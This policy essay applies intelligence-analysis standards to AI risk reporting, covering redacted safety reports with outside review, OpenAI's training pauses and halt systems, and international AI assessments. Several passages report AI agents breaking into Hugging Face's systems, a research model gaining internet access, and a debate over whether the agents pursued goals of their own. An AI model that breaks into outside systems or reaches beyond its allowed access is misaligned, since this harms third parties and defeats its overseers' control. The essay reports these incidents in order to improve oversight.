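Declassified key judgments can show how sure the agencies are and where they disagree, but not whether the evidence justifies that confidence or disagreement. The white paper's claims that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons were wrong, while the Iran judgment held up. Both texts sounded confident, and a reader with only those texts couldn't have known which was right.

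Key judgments are therefore closer to testimony than to an argument. A reader can grade them much as they would grade a developer's claim, by looking at the agency's record, access and motives. A published dissent helps because it shows that someone who saw the secret evidence wasn't persuaded. The absence of a dissent means less when agencies with relevant expertise took no part, or when editors may have removed a dissent.

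### AI reports with missing passages

AI companies also publish conclusions without all the evidence, since the full text might help attackers or competitors. Anthropic has tried letting an outside organization read the secret version and publish its own opinion, which the intelligence agencies didn't do in any of the four cases.

The first such review, METR (2025), came in October 2025 and covered a report on sabotage risk by Anthropic. In the report, Anthropic argued that its models posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR saw both the redacted and unredacted versions, and its exchange with Anthropic led to changes in both the report and the review. METR also received written answers to questions and an internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and it interviewed key employees.

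METR repeated the exercise for the model Claude Opus 4.6. In METR (2026), the reviewers assessed the general nature of the redactions and whether they agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that the earlier work drew on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. When Anthropic planned changes to the Opus 4.6 report, METR published a separate version of its review for each version of the report, with an appendix explaining the differences, so readers could tell which text METR was endorsing or criticizing.

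METR's report on AI agents inside four companies has the clearest statement about missing evidence. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". This is useful, but it covers only METR's conclusions about agents deliberately causing harm, not the risk that criminals will misuse the same models.

A reviewer's favorable statement is reassuring only if the reviewer would probably have objected to a bad redaction. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that the redactions hide something important. If the reviewer would object to that 80% of the time, a favorable statement lowers the chance to about 6%. If the reviewer would object only 20% of the time, because they saw just part of the text or feared losing access, the statement lowers it only to about 21%.

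A reviewer who compares two versions of a report also can't find what is missing from both. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons had not run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 50,000 people. The same setting turned off both blocking and logging. If nobody at Anthropic had noticed this by February, a reviewer could have read all of that month's risk report without learning of it.

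Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but hadn't done so. Zvi recommends that it request one next time.

Government evaluators have to withhold evidence too, because publishing their test tasks could help developers train models to pass. They can still publish the number of attempts and successes, as AISI did for Mythos Preview. The US government did much worse with its own test of Mythos on classified systems, which the public knew about only from a senator's remark and an anonymous official. Two sentences on what flaws the model found and whether anyone had confirmed that it could exploit them might have prevented much of the confusion without identifying any of the systems.

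### OpenAI's accounts of its pauses

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some training after the Hugging Face breach. Fortune (2026) reported in its headline that the company had paused AI training for two weeks, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a narrower pause. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results, on the latest models intended for deployment. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

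The company also described a new automated monitoring system, designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. According to Fortune, staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. So a run could continue for an hour after the system detects a real problem, in addition to any time the system took to detect it.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a second pause. The company had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

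An outsider with access to the right records could check these claims separately:

| OpenAI's claim | What would confirm it |
|---|---|
| The pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. | Computing logs for every model the pause covered |
| The research model's internet access was "limited". | Network records showing what the model could reach and what it did |
| A halt order works within 35 seconds. | Several unannounced drills on running jobs |

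The word "limited" most needs outside review because it is OpenAI's own judgment of how serious the incident was. OpenAI could let a reviewer read the network records and publish one sentence on whether the word is fair, without revealing how the model got out.

### A procedure for publishing

The four intelligence cases and METR's reviews suggest a workable procedure for an AI company or government evaluator:

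1. **Write the public conclusions first.** Before anyone approves the full report, draft its conclusions for readers who don't know the subject, and state near the top what the report doesn't cover. Treverton recommends assuming that key judgments will become public. The draft must still change if the analysis does. As Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, points out, a draft of the Iraq white paper existed in July 2002, before Congress had even asked for the estimate.
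2. **Mark each omission and give the reason.** Acceptable reasons might include security, privacy and a contract with another company. Editors should never remove a caveat for reasons of style.
3. **Keep the dissents.** Say how many people disagreed, how relevant their expertise is and what estimate they would have given.
4. **Ask an outsider to compare the versions.** The reviewer should read the full text, choose the wording of the statement and be free to publish an objection.
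5. **Set a date for a fuller release.** Some secrets expire, such as the details of a software flaw once users have installed the fix.

The result for an imaginary model might look like this:

> Model X probably cannot break into a well-defended network without human help (about 70%). Confidence in this estimate is moderate because the tests were realistic but few. One of four internal reviewers, a network security specialist, put the figure at 45%. The estimate does not cover models used only inside the company. The company has omitted two passages that describe working attacks and one that names a customer. An outside reviewer read all three and found nothing that would change the estimate, but saw no need to omit the passage naming the customer. The company will publish the attack descriptions by June 2027.

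Readers still can't examine the attacks. But they know that a specialist disagreed, and they can ask in June 2027 whether the company kept its promise.

### Objections

Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence in 2007, concluded from the Iran estimate that agencies should try not to publish key judgments at all. That would prevent a public uproar only if the judgments stayed secret, and Vice President Cheney observed at the time that "everything leaks". If the Iran judgment had leaked while the rest of the text was still classified, officials would have found it harder to explain what it meant.

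Writing for the public could also make analysts more timid. A company's lawyers might soften the conclusions before the technical staff have agreed on them. The outside reviewer can guard against this by checking that the probabilities and dissents in the public version match those the company's managers used internally.

Marking where text was omitted can reveal sensitive information. For example, a competitor who sees a gap in a paragraph about one supplier learns where to look. In such cases, the company can publish just the number of omitted passages and the reasons for omitting them, and disclose their locations only to the reviewer.

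The most serious objection is selective declassification, in which officials release the secrets that help them and keep the rest. As director of national intelligence, Ratcliffe declassified Russian intelligence containing damaging allegations about Democrats while acknowledging that it might not be true, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). Within days of becoming CIA director, he published the agency's new judgment on the origin of COVID-19. Lillis notes in *CIA assesses lab leak most plausible source of Covid-19* that Ratcliffe had long favored the lab-leak theory. The analysts may have reached the judgment without him, since *Chairman Cotton Statement on CIA Findings on Covid Origins* (2025), from Senator Tom Cotton's office, dates it to the last days of the Biden administration.

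The dispute over the COVID-19 files continued in 2026. In June, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, released documents that she said showed that the government scientist Anthony Fauci had influenced intelligence assessments of the virus's origins (IANS, *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments*, 2026). In November, a retired CIA officer disputed ODNI's position that it couldn't release more records, saying that reports on the subject remained readable after redaction. The officer's account appears in Kamb's *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (2026), written for an advocacy group. An independent reviewer with access to the files could help settle whether ODNI can release more.

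Genuine documents can mislead badly when an interested party chooses them. Suppose an agency holds ten reports on a disputed question, and each is equally likely to favor either side. About 95% of the time, an official who wants to support one side could find three favorable reports to release. Three reports chosen at random would all favor that side only one time in eight.

A rule set in advance can limit the choice of whether to publish, but only if the people in charge can't easily override it. McConnell made it policy in October 2007 not to declassify key judgments, and Bush published the Iran judgments less than six weeks later. An AI company could commit more firmly by announcing before a test that it will publish a summary by a certain date whatever the result, and by giving the outside reviewer the right to publish one if the company doesn't.

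## Checking whether a report meets the standards

ODNI's Analytic Integrity and Standards Group checks whether analysts' work meets ICD 203. Every year it rates a random sample of products from across the agencies and sends Congress a summary.

Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes how two evaluators separately rate a product on each tradecraft standard, from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent), then discuss their ratings until they agree. A third evaluator checks the result. Individual agencies have similar programs. At the Defense Intelligence Agency, the evaluators come from a different division than the one that wrote the product. The agency reports only combined scores because it wants to find out what its analysts need to learn, not to grade individuals.

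ODNI's group usually leaves out accuracy because it is so hard to judge. Its rating scale has a criterion called accuracy, but the levels are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", so it measures how plainly analysts commit themselves. For example, "AI could disrupt hospitals" is unclear, while "An AI agent will shut down a hospital's computers by 2028 unless hospitals improve their defenses" is conditioned. Without the "unless" clause, the second forecast is unconditioned and could get the top rating even if it turned out to be false.

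### Do the raters agree?

In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman tested whether different people give the same report similar ratings. Postgraduate students in London rated reports on invented reasoning problems, using a simplified version of ODNI's scale with eight criteria. In the first experiment, the students only read the scale beforehand. In the second, a new set of students also spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three, agreeing on ratings for a practice report.

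| | Reading only | Reading and group practice |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 41 | 36 |
| Reports | 27 | 13 |
| Agreement among three raters (1 is perfect) | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 95% confidence interval for agreement | −0.33 to 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.89 |
| Average gap between two raters' totals, out of 24 | 5.4 points | 4.1 points |
| Correlation with experienced evaluators' scores | 0.29 | 0.61 |

Marcoci and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, but both confidence intervals include zero. They also chose the 13 reports because students in the first experiment had disagreed about them most, so agreement would probably have risen somewhat even without practice. Students who practiced together then rated the same report, so a generous group and a strict group would each look consistent, even though the two might have disagreed about any given report. Neither problem easily explains the stronger correlation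 with experienced evaluators, so the practice probably helped.

Practice didn't improve raters' agreement on how well a report described its sources, or on its accuracy or logic. This is a problem for AI assessment, which depends heavily on sourcing. Individual raters remained unreliable after practice, so Marcoci and colleagues advise against leaving a review to one person.

Adding up the ratings also lets a report with bad logic score well. A report that gets 0 for logic and 3 for everything else totals 21 out of 24. One that gets 3 for logic and 2 for everything else totals only 17, although most readers would be better off with the second. Marcoci and colleagues didn't know how ODNI combines its ratings, but they also tried a system in which a report needs a minimum rating on every criterion to get a high overall grade. That seems better for AI reports, because good charts can't make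 up for a bad argument.

Riehle cites a warning from Tim van Gelder, who has studied the rating scale, that tired or bored raters may just tick boxes. Such a rater might give a 3 to any report with a section called "Alternative explanations". To rate that section properly, the rater has to think of explanations the authors missed, which can take as much work as the original analysis. Starting from full marks and deducting points for specific faults is quicker, but it gives authors less feedback on what they did well.

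### Meeting the standards, being right and being useful

A high rating shows only that a product meets the standards. Riehle distinguishes this from whether its judgments were accurate and whether the product affected a decision.

In October 1990, the National Intelligence Council predicted that Yugoslavia would break up within about a year and that severe ethnic conflict would follow. Croatia and Slovenia declared independence the next June, and violence broke out. Riehle thinks the estimate would have scored well against most of ICD 203's standards, had they existed. But it had little effect on US policy. Officials were preoccupied with the Soviet Union, and two senior ones considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia. The estimate also gave them little to act on, because it concluded that the United States and its allies could not do much to keep the country together.

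A report can meet the standards and still be wrong. If an assessor correctly puts the chance of an event at 80%, the event will not happen one time in five.

A report's influence is a poor test by itself, since a persuasive false report does more harm than one nobody reads. Influence is also hard to measure, because decision-makers have many sources and seldom say which one changed their minds. The publisher of an AI risk report could estimate its influence by asking a few regulators about their plans before and after they read it.

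Nobody has established that products with better ratings are more often right. Marcoci and colleagues left that question for later research. They quote the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers, who describe the agencies' reliance on process standards as "a massive institutional bet".

The Multisource AI Scorecard Table, which turns the nine tradecraft standards into criteria for AI systems that help analysts, has a similar gap. In *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi and colleagues (2023) built a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of each of two tools, one for checking identities and one for summarizing text. The 177 experts who tried them generally rated the high-scoring versions better, and people who rated a tool higher trusted it more. But higher ratings didn't necessarily mean that people and the tool performed better together. Extra trust in a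 tool that is no more accurate could make decisions worse.

### How often forecasts come true

In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of Communist intentions and judged 25 correct, three incorrect and eight "not yet proved incorrect". The correct ones made up 89% of the settled cases, but the committee admitted that it had worded some judgments "somewhat equivocally". It had also failed to foresee the Berlin blockade and North Korea's attack on South Korea, and a score based only on the forecasts analysts made leaves out such failures to warn.

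Modern figures can be just as hard to interpret. According to Riehle, a 2016 ODNI report found that 87% of judgments about the future across the agencies "tested accurate", compared with about 56% at the Office of Naval Intelligence. The report also classed 45% of judgments as "unclear". If the 45% refers to the naval office, the two categories cover roughly all of its judgments and leave almost none that were inaccurate, so "accurate" may have meant only that a judgment was clear enough to check.

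The best evidence comes from the Canadian unit that put numbers beside its verbal estimates. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 of the unit's forecasts about the Middle East and Africa. Two experts from outside the unit judged what had happened. By Riehle's account, 5% of the time the analysts wrongly predicted that an event would not happen, and 7% of the time they wrongly predicted that one would. About 80% of the forecasts were clear enough to score.

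Mandel and Barnes found that the analysts were very good at discrimination, meaning they gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. Their calibration was also very good, in that events they called 80% likely happened roughly 80% of the time. Their main fault was underconfidence, which means they expressed more doubt than their record justified, especially on harder questions and those that mattered more to policy. This may be because a confident mistake on an important question is particularly embarrassing.

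The study covers one unit, whose managers cared more than most about numbers, and some of its questions were easy. It also can't show that ICD 203 improves accuracy, because the directive doesn't apply to the unit's Canadian analysts.

### Running a calibration check

To check calibration, a reviewer groups forecasts by their stated probability and counts how many in each group came true. The results below are invented.

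| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| 30% | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 70% | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| 90% | 40 | 39 | 98% |

These assessors were underconfident, because likely events happened more often than they said and unlikely ones less often. They could correct for this by writing 85% where they would have written 70%. Mandel and Barnes found that adjusting the Canadian forecasts this way substantially reduced the underconfidence.

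Calibration isn't enough by itself. Of the 120 events, 62 happened, so someone who gave every event a probability of 52% would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts wouldn't have helped anyone tell which events were more likely.

Small groups of forecasts can also mislead. If perfectly calibrated assessors make 20 forecasts at 70%, there is about an 11% chance that at least 17 will come true. The observed share could easily be 20 percentage points away from the true rate with 20 forecasts, but the margin falls to about 6 points with 200.

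An annual AI risk report that made 20 forecasts at 70% in each edition would take a decade to reach 200. Several organizations could reach that number sooner by pooling their forecasts, but this would test the group and not each member. Each forecast would need a probability, a date and an event that outsiders could recognize. The people who judge the outcomes should not see the probabilities, because knowing that an assessor said 90% might sway them in a borderline case.

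Forecasts about AI also tend to be right or wrong together. If 30 of them assume that models will improve at last year's pace, and progress speeds up, all 30 could be wrong for the same reason. A reviewer should treat that as closer to one mistake than 30, and look for forecasts from several years and on different subjects.

Warnings can also change what happens. The commander of Estonia's defense forces reportedly told his intelligence chief, "Failure is written into your job description." If the chief warns of an attack and the army's preparations deter it, the warning looks false. Similarly, hospitals might prevent a predicted AI attack by improving their defenses. Assessors can forecast what will happen if defenses stay as they are, but nobody can score that forecast if the defenses change.

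Calibration checks can't directly test an estimate that a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening in the next decade, but reviewers can check forecasts of earlier steps toward one, such as whether a model will break into a defended network by a certain date. They can also ask outsiders each year to list the most important AI events, then count how many the report had considered. This would catch omissions like the Joint Intelligence Committee's.

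### Political pressure

ICD 203 requires analysis to be independent of political considerations, but it relies on analysts, managers and reviewers whose superiors can dismiss them. The analytic ombuds is supposed to help when an analyst's managers are the problem.

In *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, Zulauf (2021) describes serving as ombuds in 2020, when analysts complained about how officials were handling intelligence on Russian and Chinese election interference. Zulauf concluded that John Ratcliffe, then the director of national intelligence, and other leaders had violated the law and intelligence directives. He told Ratcliffe this in person, carrying a signed resignation letter. Ratcliffe sent his report to the Senate Intelligence Committee unchanged. The system worked only because Zulauf was willing to lose his job and Ratcliffe chose not to interfere.

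Analysts often face pressure that isn't partisan. In a 2022 ODNI survey, 18% of respondents across the agencies said they had experienced distortion or suppression of analysis in the past year. Among those with complaints about the President's Daily Brief, 24% mainly blamed pressure to reach a consensus and 15% blamed efforts to distort or suppress analysis because of who would read it. Only 59% of respondents knew what the intelligence community's ombuds does.

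The current dispute is more serious. In April 2025, the National Intelligence Council concluded that the Venezuelan government had not directed the gang Tren de Aragua's entry into the United States, which undercut the Trump administration's case in court. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) reports that an aide to Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the assessment, and that Gabbard removed the chair in May after he refused. In 2026 Bill Pulte, who succeeded Gabbard as acting director, dismissed at least 21 of the council's career staff.

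In February 2026, Ratcliffe, now director of the CIA, ordered 19 CIA products retracted or substantially revised. The CIA (2026) said they fell short of tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them after reviewing hundreds of products from the past decade, and an internal CIA review agreed. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, a July article for the legal site Lawfare, called the retractions an example of leaders using ICD 203 as a pretext. Curlee is a former CIA analyst who served in both the Biden and second Trump White Houses.

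The administration says it is removing politics from intelligence. Just Security quotes Ratcliffe as saying the CIA's restructuring was meant to eliminate "well-documented politicization" by "bad actors in the past". WORLD's *U.S. revokes security clearance for dozens of officials* reports that when Gabbard revoked 37 clearances in August 2025, she accused the holders of politicizing intelligence, mishandling secrets or failing to follow professional standards.

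Each side accuses the other of politicization, and would probably do so whether or not it was true, so the accusations are weak evidence. The removal of an official soon after he refused to change an assessment is much better evidence of pressure, if the account is right. The retractions are harder to judge. The CIA published redacted versions of three of the 19 retracted products, and Stabile (2026) argues in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* that the analysis in one of them was strong. The CIA could make its case more convincing by mixing the 19 products with similar ones and having evaluators from other agencies rate them all without knowing which had been retracted.

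Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes a report in The Atlantic that significantly more CIA employees now tell the agency's ombuds they are concerned about political influence. This finding comes from a voluntary survey, so worried employees may have been more likely to reply, and the results are not public.

ODNI's directive calls the community's ombuds independent, but Curlee points out that the ombuds still reports to the leaders who may be applying the pressure. Curlee proposes that the ombuds report directly to the congressional oversight committees, and that removing the ombuds require advance written notice. Agency heads would also have to give Congress written reasons for retracting a product, and preserve any dissents. Curlee doubts that such laws would restrain an administration willing to bend them, but they would at least make interference harder to hide.

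People who review safety reports inside AI companies have the same weakness, because they usually work for the managers who want to release the model. A company could require its board to approve any dismissal of a reviewer and let the reviewer give their own account of the reasons to an outside evaluator.

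## Using the standards in public international assessments of AI

Two international bodies publish wide-ranging assessments of AI for governments and the public. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in Britain. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Neither has to follow ICD 203, but both have their own rules on many of the same subjects. The table draws on Bengio and colleagues for the safety report and on the United Nations' preliminary report of July 2026 for the panel.

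| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | A team of more than 30, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | 40 experts, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs |
| Reviewers | Government nominees, senior researchers, civil society groups and 18 companies | The members themselves, with wider consultation to follow |
| Evidence | Material published before December 2025 | Existing research on non-military AI |
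| Who decides the content | The writing team, which uses reviewers' comments "where appropriate" | The members, by "broad consensus" |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

The US government takes little part in either the safety report or the UN panel. The safety report names 29 countries that nominated advisers, and the United States is not among them. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) give the same total in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The United States also voted against appointing the UN panel's members. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported a vote of 117 to 2, with China and Russia in favor and only Paraguay joining the United States. Two Americans serve on the panel, but it can hardly count on help from the government with the most leverage over the leading AI companies.

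The two bodies are also less independent than they look. Besides Bengio, at least two members of the UN panel were senior advisers to the safety report. The panel's July report cites the safety report for the statement that assurance of safety largely depends on "developer goodwill", and lists that report twice in its references under different numbers. A government that reads this warning in both reports is probably getting it from a single source.

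### How they handle uncertainty and company evidence

In their safety report, Bengio and colleagues write that between now and 2030 "it is plausible that progress could slow or plateau", continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. These possibilities cover almost every outcome, and Bengio and colleagues don't say which is most likely. The report does also include forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries.

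The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, such as whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies. Its September brief on the Hugging Face breach, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that people will stay in control.

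Declining to put a number on an unprecedented catastrophe is defensible, but the brief could have estimated the chance of a nearer event, such as another developer's agents breaking into an outside company's systems by the end of 2027. Under ICD 203's accuracy standard, analysts are supposed to make difficult judgments like this one, and outsiders could check the estimate.

Both bodies acknowledge how much they depend on companies for information. Bengio and colleagues say that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. The UN panel says that government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, nevertheless described its findings about AI's unequal benefits as "independently verified" in a UN statement. The panel's job is to review existing research,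 not to confirm what happened inside a company.

### What changes when an assessment is public

Analysts writing a secret estimate usually know who will read it and what that person has to decide, but a public assessment serves many governments with different interests. Suppose one government would pay for a safeguard if the risk were above 10%, and another only if it were above 40%. Both could decide if the assessment put the risk at "about 25%", but not if it called the risk "plausible". Numbers also translate better. The UN panel published its July summary in six languages, and even readers of English disagree about what "likely" means.

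Public assessments can name their sources, and outsiders can repeat some of the work. If anyone can rerun a benchmark on a released model, the developer's record of reliability hardly matters. Authors can therefore reserve long source descriptors for claims that outsiders cannot test, such as what happened during a security incident.

Agreement among authors from rival states is more convincing, because national bias would usually lead them to different conclusions. It is also harder to reach. If each of 40 members independently had a 95% chance of accepting a sentence, all 40 would accept it only 13% of the time. The UN panel avoids this problem by requiring only broad consensus, but readers can't tell whether 39 members agreed or 25. For its main conclusions, the panel could publish the range of members' estimates without names, so that a member could disagree with a government's position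 without doing so in public.

The governments and companies that an assessment covers may also contribute to it and review it. Some of the companies that reviewed the safety report, such as OpenAI, are also among its subjects. AISI, which tests companies' models, provides part of the report's secretariat. According to Minkara, the UN panel's members come from companies, governments and universities. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the companies it has assessed.

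Ties like these don't show that any finding is wrong, but readers should know about them. It would also help if the safety report published its reviewers' comments and its authors' replies, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. Readers could then see whether a company had asked for a sentence about itself to be softened, and how the authors responded.

#### Evidence nobody has to provide

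ICD 203 asks analysts to use all available sources, and an intelligence service can often send someone to find a source it lacks. The international bodies have no collectors and can't compel anyone to give them evidence. After the Hugging Face breach, a group of state attorneys general instructed OpenAI to preserve its records, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The UN panel, which had no such power, relied in its brief on disclosures by the two companies, wider research and METR's investigation, which the institute describes as short and limited to specific questions.

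A panel can still ask every leading developer the same precise question, such as whether its AI agents have ever broken into an outside system, and publish the replies. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a particular company has had such an incident. If companies that have had one decline to answer 60% of the time, and companies that haven't decline 20% of the time, a refusal raises the probability to 43%. If lawyers make every company decline, a refusal leaves the probability at 20%.

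Asking everyone would also correct a bias in how panels choose their cases. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, ask why the panel started with this incident. One likely reason is that both companies and outside investigators had published so much about it. But if panels write only about well-documented incidents, companies may disclose less about their breaches to avoid an international report.

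Publishing a test can also spoil it, because models can memorize the answers. An international assessment should therefore describe how a test worked and who can inspect it, without printing the questions.

Timing is another problem for a public body that works by consultation. The safety report's evidence ends before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and before the Hugging Face breach. The UN panel's briefs address this problem well. The first came out about two months after the breach, as an advance unedited version, and the panel has promised to post updates and list the earlier versions. The updates would meet ICD 203's standard on changed judgments if the panel also explained in each one what had changed and why.

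### Which tools transfer

| Tool | Does it transfer? | Reason, or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Letter for source reliability | No | The legal and diplomatic costs are too high for what readers would learn. |
| Number for information credibility | Altered | Use words that say who has confirmed the claim. |
| Source descriptors and source summary statements | Whole | They are easier to write when most sources are public. |
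| Tracing reports to their origins | Whole | Outsiders can repeat the tracing and correct it. |
| Comparing rival explanations | Altered | Authors estimate separately, and the panel publishes the spread. |
| Deception checklists | Altered | Use them to decide what to check, and publish evidence instead of suspicions. |
| Estimating what a search would have found | Whole | "No evidence" is just as ambiguous in a public report. |
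| Likelihood terms | Altered | Put the number first and the word second. |
| Confidence levels | Altered | Replace the label with reasons and the range of authors' estimates. |
| Outside attestation of redacted evidence | Altered | The reviewers should come from several countries, including rivals. |
| Rating finished products | Altered | The raters should not work for governments or companies that took part. |
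| Calibration checks | Whole | Anyone can score a published forecast. |

The General Assembly restricted the UN panel to "the non-military domain", so the panel can't assess a secret military AI program, however good its search methods are.

Comparing rival explanations may work better in public than in secret, because critics can supply an explanation the authors underrated. Tucker and colleagues supplied one for the Hugging Face brief in about two weeks. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because it gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate options and enforced its rules weakly. In its press release, the panel also mentions neglected cybersecurity, but it is more concerned that training may lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

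Both explanations predict the break-in, so it does little to show which is right. A passage that Tucker and colleagues quote from the brief might be better evidence. It describes agents that risked getting no reward to benefit the group, which seems less likely if each agent was only taking shortcuts to its own fixed goal. Tucker and colleagues object that an agent's written reasoning shows only what text was plausible given its training and context, not what it intended. Investigators could partly get around this objection by checking whether the agents acted in ways that gave up reward, rather than relying only on what they wrote.

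### Grading a company or a state by name

The reliability letter is the hardest part to use in public. An intelligence service can grade a foreign ministry E because the ministry never sees the grade. A public panel that graded a named company D, "not usually reliable", could face a lawsuit, and the company might stop sharing its test results. The UN panel's members have some protection because they are UN "experts on mission", who have legal immunity for what they write in that role. But after a UN expert on judicial independence gave a magazine interview in 1995, companies in Malaysia sued him for defamation, and the International Court of Justice did not advise that he was immune until 1999. The safety report's writers don't have that status. Grading a state could be riskier, because the General Assembly appoints the UN panel's members and an offended government could campaign against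 them. Even naming a company can become a diplomatic matter. Shang's (2026) report on the September brief for China's state news agency, *联合国人工智能小组评估美国智能体“越界”事件*, referred in its headline to "American" AI agents crossing the line.

The letter would also have little behind it, because nobody keeps a full record of which companies' claims proved true. Grading claims instead avoids most of these costs. For the Hugging Face brief, the grades might look like this:

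| Claim | Basis | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face's own logs as well as OpenAI's account | Confirmed by a second party |
| No human directed the individual steps | OpenAI's records, some of which outside investigators read | Partly confirmed |
| The activity began in May | OpenAI's account of weeks that the investigators did not cover | Developer's account only |

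OpenAI would have trouble objecting to the third grade, because the grade doesn't accuse it of anything and OpenAI could improve it by letting someone examine the earlier records. The same approach works for states. A diplomat would find it hard to dispute the statement "The government says it has closed the site, and no outsider has visited" except by arranging a visit.

Readers do lose something without the source's letter, since Samet's captains still gave it considerable weight when they could also see the number. But a panel that published its graded claims and updated them as evidence came in would gradually create the missing record. Readers could then count how often a company's unconfirmed claims had held up.

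### Would intelligence methods corrupt the science?

A scientist might object to using these methods because intelligence services developed them to serve one government, with evidence that outsiders couldn't see. A panel that adopts them may get used to accepting confidential briefings and asking readers to trust its judgment of sources they can't examine. The briefings would come mostly from the few governments with large intelligence services, each with its own interests. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, scientists need freedom from political influence for their assessments to be credible, and institutions lose authority when they get this balance wrong.

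National bias could affect assessments even if every assessor were honest. Suppose an American assessor thinks there is a 40% chance that China has a large undeclared data center, and a Chinese assessor thinks there is a 10% chance. They agree that a new satellite report has a likelihood ratio of 3. The American's estimate rises to 67% and the Chinese assessor's to 25%, so one would call the claim likely and the other unlikely. If they each chose an Admiralty number for the report based on what they already believed, they would seem to disagree about the report itself. If the panel published the likelihood ratio, readers could apply it to their own starting estimates.

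The reply to the objection about secrecy is that scientists have no settled rule for weighing evidence they can't inspect. They can ask for the data and disclose conflicts of interest, but neither helps them decide how far to believe a company that describes its own unreleased model and refuses to share the records. Leaving such claims out isn't neutral, because on some questions there is almost no other evidence. The safety report already uses this kind of testimony. It marks the company documents it cites with an asterisk but doesn't show how much weight each one gets.

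Other fields have partial answers. Drug regulators, for example, inspect confidential trial data and publish their conclusions, but they can refuse to approve a drug if the company withholds the data. An AI panel has no such power. It therefore seems right to borrow the intelligence services' methods for weighing testimony but not their secrecy. A panel could agree to label any evidence that its readers can't see, and never to base a main conclusion on that evidence alone. Its conclusions would then sometimes be weaker than those a government could reach in private.

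### The US intelligence director's role in AI

The US official who oversees ICD 203 is now also partly responsible for AI policy. In October 2026 President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes Clayton's new job as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

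Those press accounts of an announcement are good evidence of who leads the task force but not of its legal powers, and "czar" is a journalist's title. Whether Clayton can demand a company's records or delay a model's release depends on statutes and the wording of official orders. The administration's stated approach points toward cooperation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry days before the appointment, and that Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

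The director's legal duty to keep analysis objective and independent of politics is much clearer, but it conflicts with the new job. If analysts conclude that a company in the industry accord is hiding a serious risk, they will be telling the person who leads the policy of working with such companies that the policy may be failing. Clayton could reduce the conflict by letting AI assessments go out without the task force's review, though analysts might not be very reassured after the National Intelligence Council's acting chair was removed in 2025.

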